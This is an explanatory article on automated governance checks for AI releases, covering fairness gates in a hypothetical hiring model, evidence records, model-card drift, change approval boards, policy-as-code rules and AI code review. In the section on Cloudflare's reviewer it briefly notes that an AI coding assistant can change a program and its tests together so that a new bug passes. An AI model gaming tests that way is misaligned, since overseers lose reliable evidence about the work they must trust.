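# Automated, risk-scaled governance checks in AI development pipelines

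## What a governance check is, and what it is compared with

An automated governance check is a test that software runs on an AI system, or on the records about it, before the system reaches its users. The test returns pass or fail, and a fail can stop the release. Programmers have long used such tests to find crashes and security holes in ordinary software. Researchers and some companies now apply the method to requirements that used to exist only in policy documents, for example that a model treats women and men alike, or that someone can trace where its training data came from. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, reviewed 44 studies of such methods and found that the literature grew substantially only after 2023.

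Before automated governance checks, organisations had two ways of overseeing AI systems, and they still use both. People review a system before its release, or the team that built it writes a document about it.

### One change to a hiring model

A hypothetical company receives more job applications than its recruiters can read, so it uses a model to rank them, and the recruiters start at the top of the list. An engineer adds an input to the model that counts the months since the applicant last held a job. This makes the ranking slightly more accurate on past data, but it also lowers the ranking of applicants who have been at home with small children, most of whom are women.

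A pipeline is the automated sequence of steps that turns changed code, data or model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) into a running system. It starts when an engineer submits a change. *Strategies for the Integration of Software Supply Chain Security* (Chandramouli, Kautz and Torres-Arias, 2024), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the typical stages as build, test, package and deploy. Continuous integration and continuous delivery (CI/CD) is the practice of testing every change automatically and releasing those that pass. An AI release has more parts than an ordinary software release. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (Mukhopadhyay and Nalla, 2026) lists data, feature code, training code, configuration, weights, evaluation sets and the computing environment among the parts of an AI release.

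In what follows, a check is one automated test of a system or its records that returns pass or fail. The first checks are run on the data before any training. They test, for example, whether the columns are complete and whether the training set includes enough applicants of each sex and age group. Nirujan and colleagues describe research tools for this stage. One of them, AIDRIN, scores a dataset for imbalance and for the risk that someone could re-identify the people in it. Another, E-FAIR-DB, ranks suspicious links between attributes such as gender and outcomes such as loan approval. At the invented company, the data checks pass because the new column is complete and nobody wrote a rule about employment gaps.

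Next the pipeline trains the new version and tests it on old applications held back from training. One check measures accuracy. Another compares how often women and men reach the top tenth of the list. The company has set the threshold for this check, the value at which the decision changes, at 0.80, which means women must reach the top tenth at no less than 80% of the men's rate. The old model scored 0.88, but the new one scores 0.74, so it fails the check.

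Each check produces an evidence record containing the result, the version tested, the threshold applied and the time. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla's records also include a digital fingerprint of every file the check read, the company's intended use for the system, an expiry date, and the signature of the person or program that ran the test.

The evidence records go to a gate, a point in the pipeline that a release cannot pass until set checks or approvals are complete. The company has written the gate's rules in a language that a program called a policy engine can evaluate and enforce, a practice known as policy as code. Some rules block a release, and others only warn. *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (2025) gives an example of each: a critical vulnerability found in a security scan always blocks deployment, but a system whose response time exceeds 150 milliseconds goes through with extra monitoring.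 The hiring company treats its fairness rule as a blocking one, so the release stops.

The engineer caps the new input at twelve months, so that a five-year gap counts no more than a one-year gap, and retrains the model. The score is now 0.83 and every check passes, but the gate still holds the release until the head of recruitment approves it. The engineer cannot approve it instead. Chandramouli and colleagues set a similar rule for ordinary code, under which developers with approval rights may not approve their own changes.

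After release, the company keeps measuring to catch drift, which is a change in a system's inputs, data or behaviour after someone has assessed it. For example, if the company opens a warehouse, it will start to receive applications for kinds of work that the training data never covered. Drift is easy to miss because, as Nirujan and colleagues point out, a model's predictions can get worse while processor load and memory use stay normal. A harder problem is that the company never learns how the rejected applicants would have done. Nirujan and colleagues describe a version of this problem in hospitals. When a warning leads to treatment that prevents the illness, nobody can tell whether the warning was right.

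Published systems have much the same design. *From ethical principles to executable governance* (2026) describes one for a model that predicts which students will drop out of university. The system has an automated gatekeeper, a set of fairness corrections and an audit trail that reveals tampering.

### What can slip past a gate

A fail-closed gate blocks a release when a check fails or when evidence is missing. If a fairness check crashed and produced no result, a gate that blocks only on failed checks would let the release through.

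Mukhopadhyay and Nalla tested three gate designs on nine faults and manipulations. The first, which resembles common practice, released a system whenever it passed all the checks that the pipeline had scheduled. It stopped one of the nine. The second required a signed, passing record for every mandatory check and stopped three. It let through a robustness test that the model's own team had signed and a fairness result for an older dataset. The third also checked each record against the version, intended use, authorised signer and expiry date, and it stopped eight.

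None of the three detected the ninth fault, a change to the definition of the groups that a fairness test compares. Nobody had listed that definition as one of the test's dependencies, so the test's earlier pass still counted as valid.

Rerunning every check after every change takes a lot of computing time, so teams reuse old results. To measure how often reuse goes wrong, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla replayed 38,083 changes from 714 public pipelines that use Data Version Control, a tool that reruns a step only when one of its declared inputs has changed. Reuse avoided 83.4% of the runs, but in 3.3% of the changes the tool reused a result even though code or configuration behind it had changed. Steps that evaluate a model, which a gate relies on most, were the worst affected. The pair examined 40 of these cases by hand and found that 36 were real and 14 had plausibly altered the output.

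In January 2024, for example, the office that values homes for property tax in Cook County, Illinois, edited one line of its evaluation script and turned a cap into a floor in the statistics that measure how evenly the valuations treat different homes. The script was missing from the list of declared inputs, so the tool would have kept serving the old statistics. The office added its scripts to the list that August, and the replay found no stale results in the next 141 changes. Automating this repair, by adding all the code a step imports, cut the overall rate from 3.3% to 0.4% with few extra runs. Many of the public pipelines are course or personal projects, so a company's own rate could be higher or lower.

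### Review, documents and checks compared

| Form of oversight | When it acts | Who decides | What it can stop | What record it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual review before release | Before a release, or at set intervals | Reviewers, case by case | Anything the reviewers notice | A report, minutes, a signature |
| Documentation written afterwards | Once the system exists | The team that writes it | Nothing directly; a reader may act on it later | A description of the system on the day of writing |
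| Automated checks in the pipeline | On every change | Whoever set the rules and thresholds, in advance | Any release that fails a hard rule | An evidence record for each check and version |

An experienced recruiter reading the engineer's change would probably have spotted the trouble with employment gaps in a minute, before any training, though the data checks missed it. The main advantage of manual review, and a large one, is that people can object to something nobody foresaw. But the recruiter would have to review every change, and a busy team may make dozens a month. Nirujan and colleagues add that reviewers differ in what they count as correct. Technical staff tend to judge a model by its statistics over a whole population, while people from the business may care whether individual cases fall on the right side of a threshold. Muhammad, Yow and Alsenan (2026) argue more broadly in *Audit-as-code*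 that oversight by written policy and manual review is hard to enforce, scale and reproduce.

An auditor or a court could read a document about the hiring model to learn that it uses employment gaps, and why. But they could do this only after the fact, and only while the document stayed accurate. The code, the data and the setting keep changing after the team finishes writing the document.

The automated check detected the problem from its effect on the ranking, without anyone having to understand the cause. It could do this only because someone had thought to compare women with men. If the new input had hurt applicants with a disability, and nobody had written a check for that, the release would have passed every check and gone out.

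We know much less about how well automated checks work in practice than about how they are supposed to work. Many of the 44 studies propose designs or prototypes, and fewer test them in realistic production settings or over long periods. Choosing those 44 also involved a good deal of judgement, as two screeners agreed poorly on which full papers to include (a kappa of 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Everyday practice lags behind the designs. One study in the review examined 85 open-source projects that already used software libraries for fairness, privacy or explanation. Their developers mostly logged training metrics and system performance, and rarely kept the fairness results that a gate would need to check fairness.

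The three forms also mix. The head of recruitment's approval is a manual review inside a gate, and a pipeline can fill in much of a document from its evidence records.

### Matching the checks to the risk

The same company runs other AI systems, and treating them all like the hiring model would be wasteful. The company therefore assigns each system to a risk tier based on the harm it could cause. The tier determines which checks the system must pass.

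| Tier | System | Checks that must pass | Approval before release | After release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Internal search tool | Security scan, access rights, basic accuracy | A colleague's code review | Staff report errors |
| 2 | Customer chatbot | Tier 1 checks, plus tests for false answers, leaks of personal data and abusive language | Product owner | Staff read a weekly sample of conversations |
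| 3 | Hiring model | Tier 1 checks, plus data checks, fairness by sex and age, and reasons for each ranking | Head of recruitment and a reviewer from outside the team | Monthly fairness and drift checks, yearly reassessment |

Some firms scale oversight by stage of development instead. *Bridging the Governance Gap* (Deivasigamani, 2025), an opinion piece by a software consultant, recommends light controls in research, more in staging and the full set in production. If stage alone determined the controls, the search tool and the hiring model would face the same ones on the day of release.

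Canada's federal government already uses risk tiers. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire that departments must complete for systems that make or support administrative decisions. Its 65 risk questions are worth up to 169 points, and the percentage a system scores determines which of four levels it falls into. Another 41 questions cover safeguards, and earning at least 80% of those points lowers the risk score by 15%. A system with 90 risk points, 53% of the maximum, would be in Level III, but the reduction would bring it to about 45% and Level II. The level then stays the same until the department completes a new assessment, even if it adds safeguards in the meantime.

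The review and approval a system needs depend on its level. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* calls for at least one expert reviewer at Levels II and III, and more as the level rises. Before its June 2025 amendments, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* required no special approval to operate systems at Levels I and II. A Level III system needed approval from the department's most senior official, and a Level IV system needed approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

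### Tier, pass and acceptance

People often confuse three decisions about a system like the hiring model: which tier it belongs to, whether it passed its checks, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Software can add up the score that sets a system's tier, but people supply the answers, and they have reasons to understate the risk. Canada's questionnaire tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer, which is the opposite of failing closed. A team can also declare a lower tier to escape the heavier checks. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla included this among their nine manipulations by submitting a tier 3 system as tier 1, and only their strictest gate stopped it. That gate also required a separate risk classification, tied to the system's actual use, as evidence.

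Whether the system passed is the only fully mechanical decision of the three. The fairness score is 0.83 and the threshold is 0.80, so no one needs to deliberate. The result can still be unreliable. Many chatbot tests use a second language model as the judge, and Nirujan and colleagues cite work in which such judges changed their verdicts when the same material was presented in a different order. People also chose the measure and the threshold, and NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of a risk framework that the agency is now revising, warns that measurements can be oversimplified or gamed.

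A model that passes the check still carries residual risk, the risk that remains after all the safeguards. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply. With the new model's score of 0.83, about 91 women and 109 men reach the top tenth, while equal rates would put 100 of each there. The old model scored 0.88, which is closer to equal. The new model passed and is more accurate, but it puts somewhat fewer women in the top tenth. Somebody has to decide whether the gain in accuracy is worth that.

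NIST leaves that decision to each organisation. It defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives, and lets organisations set a reasonable level where no law or industry rule does. NIST's *Manage*, part of the playbook that accompanies the framework, lists four responses to a risk: mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept it. It also advises organisations to document how they accept risks. The head of recruitment accepts a risk by signing off the new model with knowledge of the figures of 91 and 109, because a responsible person has then decided to proceed despite a stated residual risk. Nobody has made that decision if the signature means only that every check passed.

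An exception is a recorded permission to release a version even though it failed a check. If the version that scored 0.74 had been ready the week before the company's yearly graduate recruitment, a manager might have wanted to release it anyway. The evidence record would still show the failure, along with the manager's name, the reason for the exception, and ideally an expiry date for the permission.

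## Model cards and other records written by hand

An outsider who read the hiring company's evidence record would learn that the new model scored 0.83 against a threshold of 0.80, but not what the model is for, which applicants it ranks badly, or why the engineer capped employment gaps at twelve months. Someone has to write those things down, and in 2018 three groups of researchers proposed standard forms for doing so.

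### What the forms contain

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers publish a one- to two-page document with every trained model they release. A model card has nine sections: basic details such as the version and a contact address, intended use, factors that may affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats. The section on intended use also lists uses that the developers advise against, an idea taken from warning labels on food and toys.

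Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to report results separately for different groups of people and for combinations of those groups. Their example is a failed 1976 lawsuit over General Motors' treatment of Black women. The judges reasoned that a company that hired many women and many Black people could not have discriminated against Black women. But the women General Motors hired as secretaries were white, and the Black people it hired for its factories were men. The hypothetical hiring company could make the same mistake, because it tests fairness by sex and by age but not for older women as a group.

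A datasheet is a similar record for a dataset. It explains why someone created the dataset, what is in it, how they collected it and what they recommend using it for. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) took the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet of its operating characteristics and test results. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) counted over fifty questions in the form. It completed datasheets for three popular datasets, then switched to a shorter format because the full one took too much work to repeat for many datasets.

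*FactSheets*, by Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues at IBM (2018), draws on the declarations in which manufacturers describe a product's safety and performance tests. A FactSheet covers a whole AI service, including its purpose, performance, safety, security and origins. The provider fills it in and the customer examines it.

All three forms exist to inform a reader. Mitchell and colleagues intended model cards for developers choosing between models, organisations deciding whether to adopt one, policymakers, and people who want to challenge a model's decision about them. Nothing in the forms stops a release. A model card can report very poor accuracy for older women and still be a good model card, and the reader has to decide whether that accuracy is tolerable. The developer also decides how much to disclose, since Mitchell and colleagues accept that a company may keep its training data and methods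 private.

### How completely people fill them in

Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, displays a model's accompanying text file under the heading "Model Card". *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed the models on the site as of October 2022. Of the 74,970 models, 32,111 (about 43%) had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. A program searched each card for keywords to identify which sections the developers had filled in.

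| Section | All 32,111 cards | Top 100 cards by downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Most developers described how they had trained their models, but more than four in five left out any evaluation. Only 639 cards had an environmental section, and people did not write most of those sections, since 542 matched text that automated training tools insert. The most downloaded models had fuller cards, but popularity is a poor measure of risk. A hiring model that one large employer downloads once could do more harm than a toy model that thousands of people try.

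Writing a decent card does not take long. One of Liang's co-authors, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending an average of 40 minutes on each. Weekly downloads of those models then rose moderately compared with 92 similar models. That gives developers a reason to write cards, though it doesn't show that users made better choices.

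Cards have since become more common. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found cards for 67% of the models on Hugging Face, about 1.25 million. Their median length was 238 words, and the shortest had 11 characters. The newest count, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026), started from 2.94 million models, selected those that other people had visibly reused, and tried to generate an inventory of what went into each. Model-card documentation was the least complete part of these inventories, with average coverage of 19.5%. Software extracted the information, so a human reader might find somewhat more.

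*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards. Over 90% included evaluation metrics, though even a superficial mention counted. About 60% mentioned uses to avoid, and only about 20% mentioned interpretability, or how someone could work out why the model gave a particular output.

For *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2022) read 132 documents themselves and asked 22 yes-or-no questions about each. The sample included model cards from Hugging Face, GitHub and companies, as well as 30 ordinary readme files whose authors never mentioned model cards. For 18 of the 22 questions, fewer than half the documents had an answer. Only 32% explained when not to use the model. While 35% discussed bias or ethics in some way, fewer than 10% supported the discussion with measurements. The "Model Card" label seems to have made little difference, since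 the Hugging Face cards contained, on average, about as much information as the ordinary readme files.

Companies did better on many of the questions, and *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reports that industry has steadily adopted model cards, datasheets and similar documents. But a card can include a section that is nearly useless. In one company's card, the discussion of ethics amounted to a statement that the developers had tried to avoid bias by leaving out demographic data. The engineer at the hiring company could have written the same sentence, but employment gaps, which are not demographic data, still pushed women down the ranking.

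### What projects log and which tools they use

Thin documents would matter less if projects kept the same facts in their logs, the records a program produces as it runs. Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, looked for such facts in the 85 open-source projects that appear in the review by Nirujan and colleagues. Foalem and colleagues classified a random sample of 340 logging commands. Of these, 249 recorded no metric, only things like debugging messages. Another 48 recorded training settings, 17 recorded performance, 15 recorded model weights, and 11 were unclear. The researchers found no fairness, privacy or explanation metrics.

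Only 14 of the 85 projects used a fairness library, so fairness results would have been rare in the sample anyway, and some teams may keep them in a notebook or a report. Even so, an auditor could not use these logs to reconstruct how fair a model's outputs had been over time. When Foalem and colleagues asked developers whether their logging supported responsible AI, one replied, "In no way, because the top-down commitment is missing."

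*How are MLOps Frameworks Used in Open Source Projects?* (Zampetti, Stocchetti and colleagues, 2026) examines eight software frameworks for building and running machine-learning systems. GitHub listed 53,925 projects as depending on them. The researchers removed tutorials, projects with few followers and projects not written in Python, which left 1,557. Of those, 969 actually used a framework in their code. The most used were Weights & Biases (447 projects) and MLflow (400), which developers use mainly to keep track of training experiments. Evidently AI and Deepchecks, which test data and models for faults and drift, were used in 23 and 5 projects. Only 24 projects ran any of the eight frameworks as a step in an automated GitHub pipeline.

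Part of the difference is probably due to effort, since a developer can start recording experiments with a few extra lines of code, while some of the other frameworks require reorganising the project. The study would also have missed teams that wrote their own fairness checks, and companies' private pipelines may be quite different.

### How a card goes out of date

Suppose the hiring company releases the model with the twelve-month cap and publishes a model card that is accurate that day. The card describes the training data as three years of applications for office jobs, gives the fairness score as 0.83, and lists manual jobs as out of scope. A separate language model writes a short reason for each ranking, and according to the card these reasons cover only skills and experience.

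In March the company opens its warehouse, and the recruiters start running applications for warehouse jobs through the model too. The model is the same, but the data have changed, and the card's description of how the company uses the model is now wrong.

In May an engineer retrains the model with the warehouse applications included. The new fairness score is 0.81, which still passes, and the release goes ahead. Software adds the new score to the evidence record, but the model card still lists 0.83 because it has to be updated by hand and nobody has done so.

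In June a recruiter edits the prompt, the written instructions for the language model, so that the reasons also mention career breaks. The code and weights haven't changed, so no engineer thinks to update the model card. In July the supplier replaces the language model's weights but keeps the old name, and the company may not know about the change.

None of these changes causes an error. Wrong code often crashes a program, but a model with a wrong card runs exactly as before, so the mistake can remain until somebody relies on the card. Nirujan and colleagues call this mismatch code–document drift. The counts of model cards do not measure it, because they only show whether a card has a section, not whether the section is still true.

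Bhat and colleagues saw this happen on a small scale. They gave eight people a notebook (a file that mixes code with written notes) and a separate model card, and asked them to improve the documentation. Six changed the card and left the notes in the notebook as they were. By the end of the task, which took about twenty minutes, the two descriptions of the same model disagreed.

### Writing the document during the work

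Those eight people were the comparison group for DocML, a tool that Bhat and colleagues built to get developers to write documentation while they are still building the model. It adds a panel beside the notebook that shows the sections of a model card. When the author points at a section title, a short explanation appears, and some sections link to good examples. The text becomes part of the notebook, so the author doesn't have to remember a separate file. DocML also links sections to the code they describe, and when the author exports the card, a message lists the sections that are still empty.

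Another eight people did the same two tasks with DocML. They first chose between two models and completed the card, then built a new model and updated the card to match. Three of the eight wrote about ethics, compared with none in the comparison group. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because if three of the sixteen people would have written about ethics anyway, there was a one in ten chance that all three would be in the DocML group. DocML helped more with keeping the two descriptions of the model together, which six of its eight users did in the first task.

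DocML did not help people notice statements that were already wrong. Bhat and colleagues had planted three false statements in each card, so each group had 24 chances to fix one. The DocML users fixed nine and the comparison group fixed ten. The study could not measure whether DocML reminds people to write cards in ordinary work, because the researchers had just told both groups about model cards. It also did not follow anyone over months of changes, when a card would go out of date.

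In *AI Cards*, Golpayegani, Hupont and colleagues (2024) focus on making the document easier to update. An AI Card is a one-page summary in nine sections, designed around the documentation that the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems, and it comes with a machine-readable version of the same information. The card has a version number and a date, and it lists each component with a link to that component's own documentation. A program can search the cards for systems that have no safeguard against discrimination, or replace an entry when a team swaps one safeguard for another. One section lists the developer's planned changes and their likely effects on performance and risk.

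Someone still has to know when a change calls for an update. Golpayegani and colleagues point out that the Act requires providers to keep their documentation current but doesn't make clear which modifications count as substantial. The recruiter's edit to the prompt might or might not qualify. The researchers asked 23 students for their opinions of AI Cards, and the students generally found them useful and gave them a usability score of 66 out of 100. The researchers did not test whether the cards stay accurate as a system changes.

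A language model could also write the card. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) compared generated cards with versions made without one of the sources. Leaving out the research paper changed the text on basic details and intended uses more than leaving out either of two technical files. Software can read a model's settings from a file, but it seems to need human-written text for much of the rest.

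### What a pass or fail leaves out

Bhat and colleagues single out Nvidia's card for PeopleNet, a model that finds people, bags and faces in images. In the card, Nvidia warns that the model may fail on objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, on objects that are more than 20% hidden, and in dark lighting. A shop owner could decide from this not to rely on PeopleNet in a dim car park. A pass on Nvidia's own tests would not have helped the owner decide, because Nvidia cannot set a threshold for every place where somebody might install a camera.

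Documents also preserve the reasons for decisions. When a team fills gaps in a dataset with the most common value, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording why the team kept the incomplete rows and what the filled cells now mean. Otherwise the next user has to work this out from the processing steps. *Data Cards* (2022), which proposes another format for describing datasets, also stresses facts that nobody could discover by inspecting the data.

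The twelve-month cap in the hiring model needs such a note. An engineer who found the cap a year later without an explanation might well remove it to gain a little accuracy. If the fairness score then fell from 0.83 to 0.80, the release would still go through.

An organisation can make a document a condition of release. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* would keep any training dataset without a datasheet out of a company's registry. Software can easily check that the file exists, but that check alone would accept a document as short as the 11-character card on Hugging Face. Software can also copy the latest fairness score from the evidence record into the card. Someone who knows how the recruiters use the model should judge whether the intended use and known limits are still right, so the head of recruitment could reread those two sections before signing.

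## Ordinary software releases: approval boards and policies written as code

The head of recruitment must sign off on every release. Companies required similar approval for ordinary software long before they had AI models to oversee. Many still send changes to a change approval board (also called a change advisory board), a committee that assesses, authorises and schedules changes to the company's computer systems. An engineer submits a ticket describing the change, and the board approves or rejects it. O'Reilly's *Change control in DevOps* traces the paperwork and meetings to ITIL, a widely used set of methods for running IT services, which assumed that changes would be big and rare.

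DORA's *Streamlining change approval* says an approval board is meant to catch risky changes and also satisfies regulations that forbid people to approve their own work. Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work* says some companies also set one up after a run of failed releases.

### Do boards prevent failures?

DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment) is a research programme, now part of Google Cloud, that surveys people who build and run software. Respondents describe how their team works and report four results: how long a finished change takes to reach users, how often the team releases, how long it takes to restore service after a failure, and what percentage of changes fail. The researchers look for practices that correlate with better results.

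In *Accelerate* (2018), Forsgren, Humble and Kim used surveys from 2014 to 2017 to examine approval by someone outside the team, such as a manager or a board. Teams that needed this approval took longer to deliver changes, released less often and recovered more slowly from failures, but their failure rate was neither higher nor lower. The book concludes that external approval is worse than having no approval process.

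The *2019 Accelerate State of DevOps Report* (Forsgren, Humble and Frazelle, 2019) drew on six years of data from over 31,000 professionals. External approval was again associated with slower delivery, and DORA again found no evidence that it was associated with fewer failures. DORA suggested that slow approval leads teams to save up their changes and release them in large batches, which contain more that can go wrong. It reports that the data supported this link between heavy approval and more failures, a stronger claim than the 2018 book made.

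All of this evidence consists of correlations between questionnaire answers. LaunchDarkly's *Top 3 takeaways from the state of devops 2019 report* shows that the survey measured the failure rate by asking people for a percentage for the main application they worked on. The best teams reported less than 15% and the worst 46% to 60%, according to *State Of Dev Ops Report*, a summary on the programmer Martin Fowler's website. These bands are so wide that a team whose board had halved its failures from 3% to 1.5% would have given the same answer.

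Cause and effect could also run the other way, with failures leading companies to create boards. Suppose a bank's payment system is so tangled that 20% of changes would fail without a board, and a board reduces that to 10%. A shop's website has no board, and 10% of its changes fail too. Comparing the two would suggest that boards make no difference, even though the bank's board halved its failures. To rule this out, researchers would have to add or remove boards at random, or at least follow the same teams before and after a change of process.

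*Implementing Technology Change* (2021), by the UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, uses firms' own records of over a million changes from 2019. About 1.6% of all changes caused an incident, compared with 3.8% of the nearly 68,000 major changes. Major changes usually get more scrutiny because firms expect them to be riskier, so their higher incident rate is not evidence that scrutiny causes incidents.

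In the FCA's review, boards approved over 90% of the major changes they considered, and at some firms the board rejected no changes all year. The FCA suspected that many boards were doing "flight control", scheduling changes more than testing them. A board that rejects nothing might still help if engineers prepare more carefully for the meeting, but the review did not measure that.

The same review also found that firms whose governance arrangements were more than a year old had fewer incidents per change, as did firms that made smaller, more frequent releases. But firms that did more of their work in the DevOps style, in which the same people build and run the software, had a slightly higher failure rate. The FCA considered its sample too small to draw a firm conclusion from this.

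The evidence is strongest against sending every change to a board. Forrester's *The New Change Management* reports that this practice did not correlate with availability or failure rates, while effective change management in general correlated strongly with availability. Puppet's *2020 State of DevOps Report* associates effective change management with automated testing and much less manual approval, though Puppet sells automation software. DORA recommends that a colleague review each change while the team is still working on it, that automated tests check for faults, and that high-risk changes get extra attention. The board would still decide which risks to accept, such as whether to release sooner at a greater risk to the business.

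DORA's more recent findings concern AI coding tools, which increase the number of changes that someone has to check. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026) cites DORA's 2024 estimate that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 7.2% fall in delivery stability. It also cites data on more than 10,000 developers, in which a 98% rise in merged changes coincided with a 91% rise in review time. The negative relationship with stability persisted in 2025, and Google Cloud (2025) attributed it to teams that lacked strong automated testing and fast feedback. These findings are also correlations and do not test approval boards, but they suggest that reviewing every change by hand is becoming harder to sustain.

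### How a policy engine works

Open Policy Agent (OPA) is a free policy engine whose users write rules in a language called Rego, mostly for cloud infrastructure. *An Empirical Study of Policy-as-Code Adoption in Open-Source Software Projects* (Foalem, Khomh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule that flags any rented server without the label auditors need. The hypothetical hiring company could use the same mechanism to control its releases.

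The pipeline first writes an input record, a small file of facts about the release:

```json
{
  "model": "applicant-ranker",
  "version": "2.4",
  "risk_tier": 3,
  "test_report": "report-2.4.html"
}
```

The company's policy contains two rules. One blocks any model without a test report, and the other requires a named approver for models in tier 3, the company's highest:

```rego
package release

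deny contains "no test report" if {
    not input.test_report
}

deny contains "tier 3 needs a named approver" if {
    input.risk_tier == 3
    not input.approver
}
```

Each rule adds its message to a list called `deny` if every line between its braces is true. The record includes a test report, so the first rule adds nothing. The tier is 3 and the record has no `approver` field, so the second rule adds its message.

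OPA returns the list as its decision, and the pipeline enforces it by continuing only if the list is empty. Once the head of recruitment approves the model and the pipeline adds the approver to the record, OPA returns an empty list and the release goes ahead. When OPA runs as a service, it can also log each decision with the input, result and time. Together with the version of the rules, that log gives the company an evidence record.

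Even two rules this short contain a trap. Suppose a faulty script leaves out the risk tier, or writes it as the text `"3"` instead of the number 3. The comparison in the second rule then does not hold, so the rule adds no message and a tier 3 model can go out without an approver. The gate is fail-closed for a missing test report but not for a missing tier. A third rule fixes this:

```rego
deny contains "risk tier missing or unknown" if {
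    not input.risk_tier in {1, 2, 3}
}
```

An empty name would still get through, because Rego treats empty text as a value. These rules also cannot check whether the test report shows a pass, or whether the approver read it. But the rules are text files, so a colleague can review any edit, and the company can test them on deliberately faulty records before relying on them.

### Who uses policy as code

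To find out how people use policy-as-code tools, Foalem and colleagues searched GitHub for projects that contained rules for at least one of nine tools. They removed projects with few followers or no activity in 2024, which left 399. OPA was the most common tool, appearing in 29% of the projects and accounting for 62% of the policy files.

Many of the projects were not working systems. Tutorials, demonstrations and other documentation made up 37%, and reusable tools and libraries another 32%. Only six projects were machine-learning pipelines, and one was AI research. The researchers also sorted a sample of 373 policy files by purpose. Security rules made up 65.4% and compliance rules 21.3%, and the rest covered costs, workflows and deployment. No category covered how a model behaves, such as whether it treats women and men alike.

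Policy as code is common for server settings but rare for AI models, at least in public projects. The study counted files but did not measure how often the rules blocked anything, so it cannot show whether they prevented harm.

The automated governance maturity model from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts OPA, has four parts. Policy means keeping the rules as versioned, tested code. Evaluation means running them continuously against the organisation's software. Enforcement means blocking or automatically fixing whatever breaks a rule, and audit means collecting evidence as the work happens rather than afterwards. An organisation can have some parts without the others. If the hiring company evaluated its rules but did not enforce them, it could record which models broke them but would not stop their release.

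### Policy Cards for AI agents

An AI agent, a system that takes actions such as making payments, needs checks after release as well as before, because it keeps choosing new actions. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a machine-readable file that accompanies each agent and sets out what the agent may do. Unlike a model card, the file contains binding rules. Each rule specifies the actor, the action, its target, the conditions, and one of three effects: allow, deny or escalate to a person.

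For example, a payments agent at a UK bank may pay up to £2,000 on its own if the customer has passed an identity check, the risk score is below 0.70, the payee is not new, and a few other conditions hold. It must escalate if the risk score is 0.70 or more, or if a new payee would receive £1,000 or more. It must refuse if the customer has not passed the identity check or the payment matches a sanctions list.

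These rules do not cover every case. A low-risk payment of £500 to a new payee fails the conditions for automatic payment, but it is too small to trigger escalation and gives no ground for refusal. The rules also overlap, because a payment with a suspicious location triggers escalation but can still meet every condition for automatic payment. Mavračić presents the rules as a selection, so others in the card may settle these cases. But a card with such gaps can still pass the validator that comes with Policy Cards, which checks for required fields, valid dates and consistent references.

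Each exception needs an approver, a justification and an expiry time. In a second example, for an agent that helps sort patients by urgency, an exception for remote clinics lasts 12 hours and requires two people's approval.

Mavračić allows two kinds of enforcement. A separate program can sit between the agent and the payment system and block forbidden payments, or the agent can read the card and apply the rules itself. The second kind depends on the agent following its instructions, which is part of what the card is supposed to guarantee. So far the evidence consists of worked examples in banking, healthcare and defence, with no results from live use.

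### Cloudflare's AI reviewer

CNCF recommends fixed rules for clear yes-or-no questions, such as whether a storage folder is open to the public, and review by language models and people for the rest. One reason for the extra review is that an AI coding assistant can change a program and its tests together, so that a new bug passes the tests.

Cloudflare, which runs network services for websites, has a collection of more than 60 engineering standards called the Codex (Reimann, *How Cloudflare enforces engineering standards using AI*). Any employee with relevant expertise can propose a standard, and the person responsible for that area of engineering gives final approval. Each requirement contains the word SHOULD or MUST.

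Once Cloudflare approves a standard, its AI reviewer points out violations but does not block changes. After a second decision moves the standard to "enforced", the reviewer can block a change that breaks a MUST requirement. This gives teams time to adapt and lets Cloudflare see how often a rule would apply before it delays work. In its first months, the reviewer flagged close to 230,000 violations and withheld approval over almost 16,000 of them, or about 7%.

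Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) explains how a review works. Several language models examine a change, each with its own subject, such as security or performance. A coordinating model merges their findings, discards those it considers false or trivial, and decides the outcome. One warning in an otherwise clean change does not prevent approval, but a critical finding blocks it. The number of models depends on a risk tier:

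| Tier | Change | Models | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Up to 10 lines in up to 20 files | 2 | $0.20 |
| Lite | Up to 100 lines in up to 20 files | 4 | $0.67 |
| Full | Anything larger, or any security-sensitive file | 7 or more | $1.68 |

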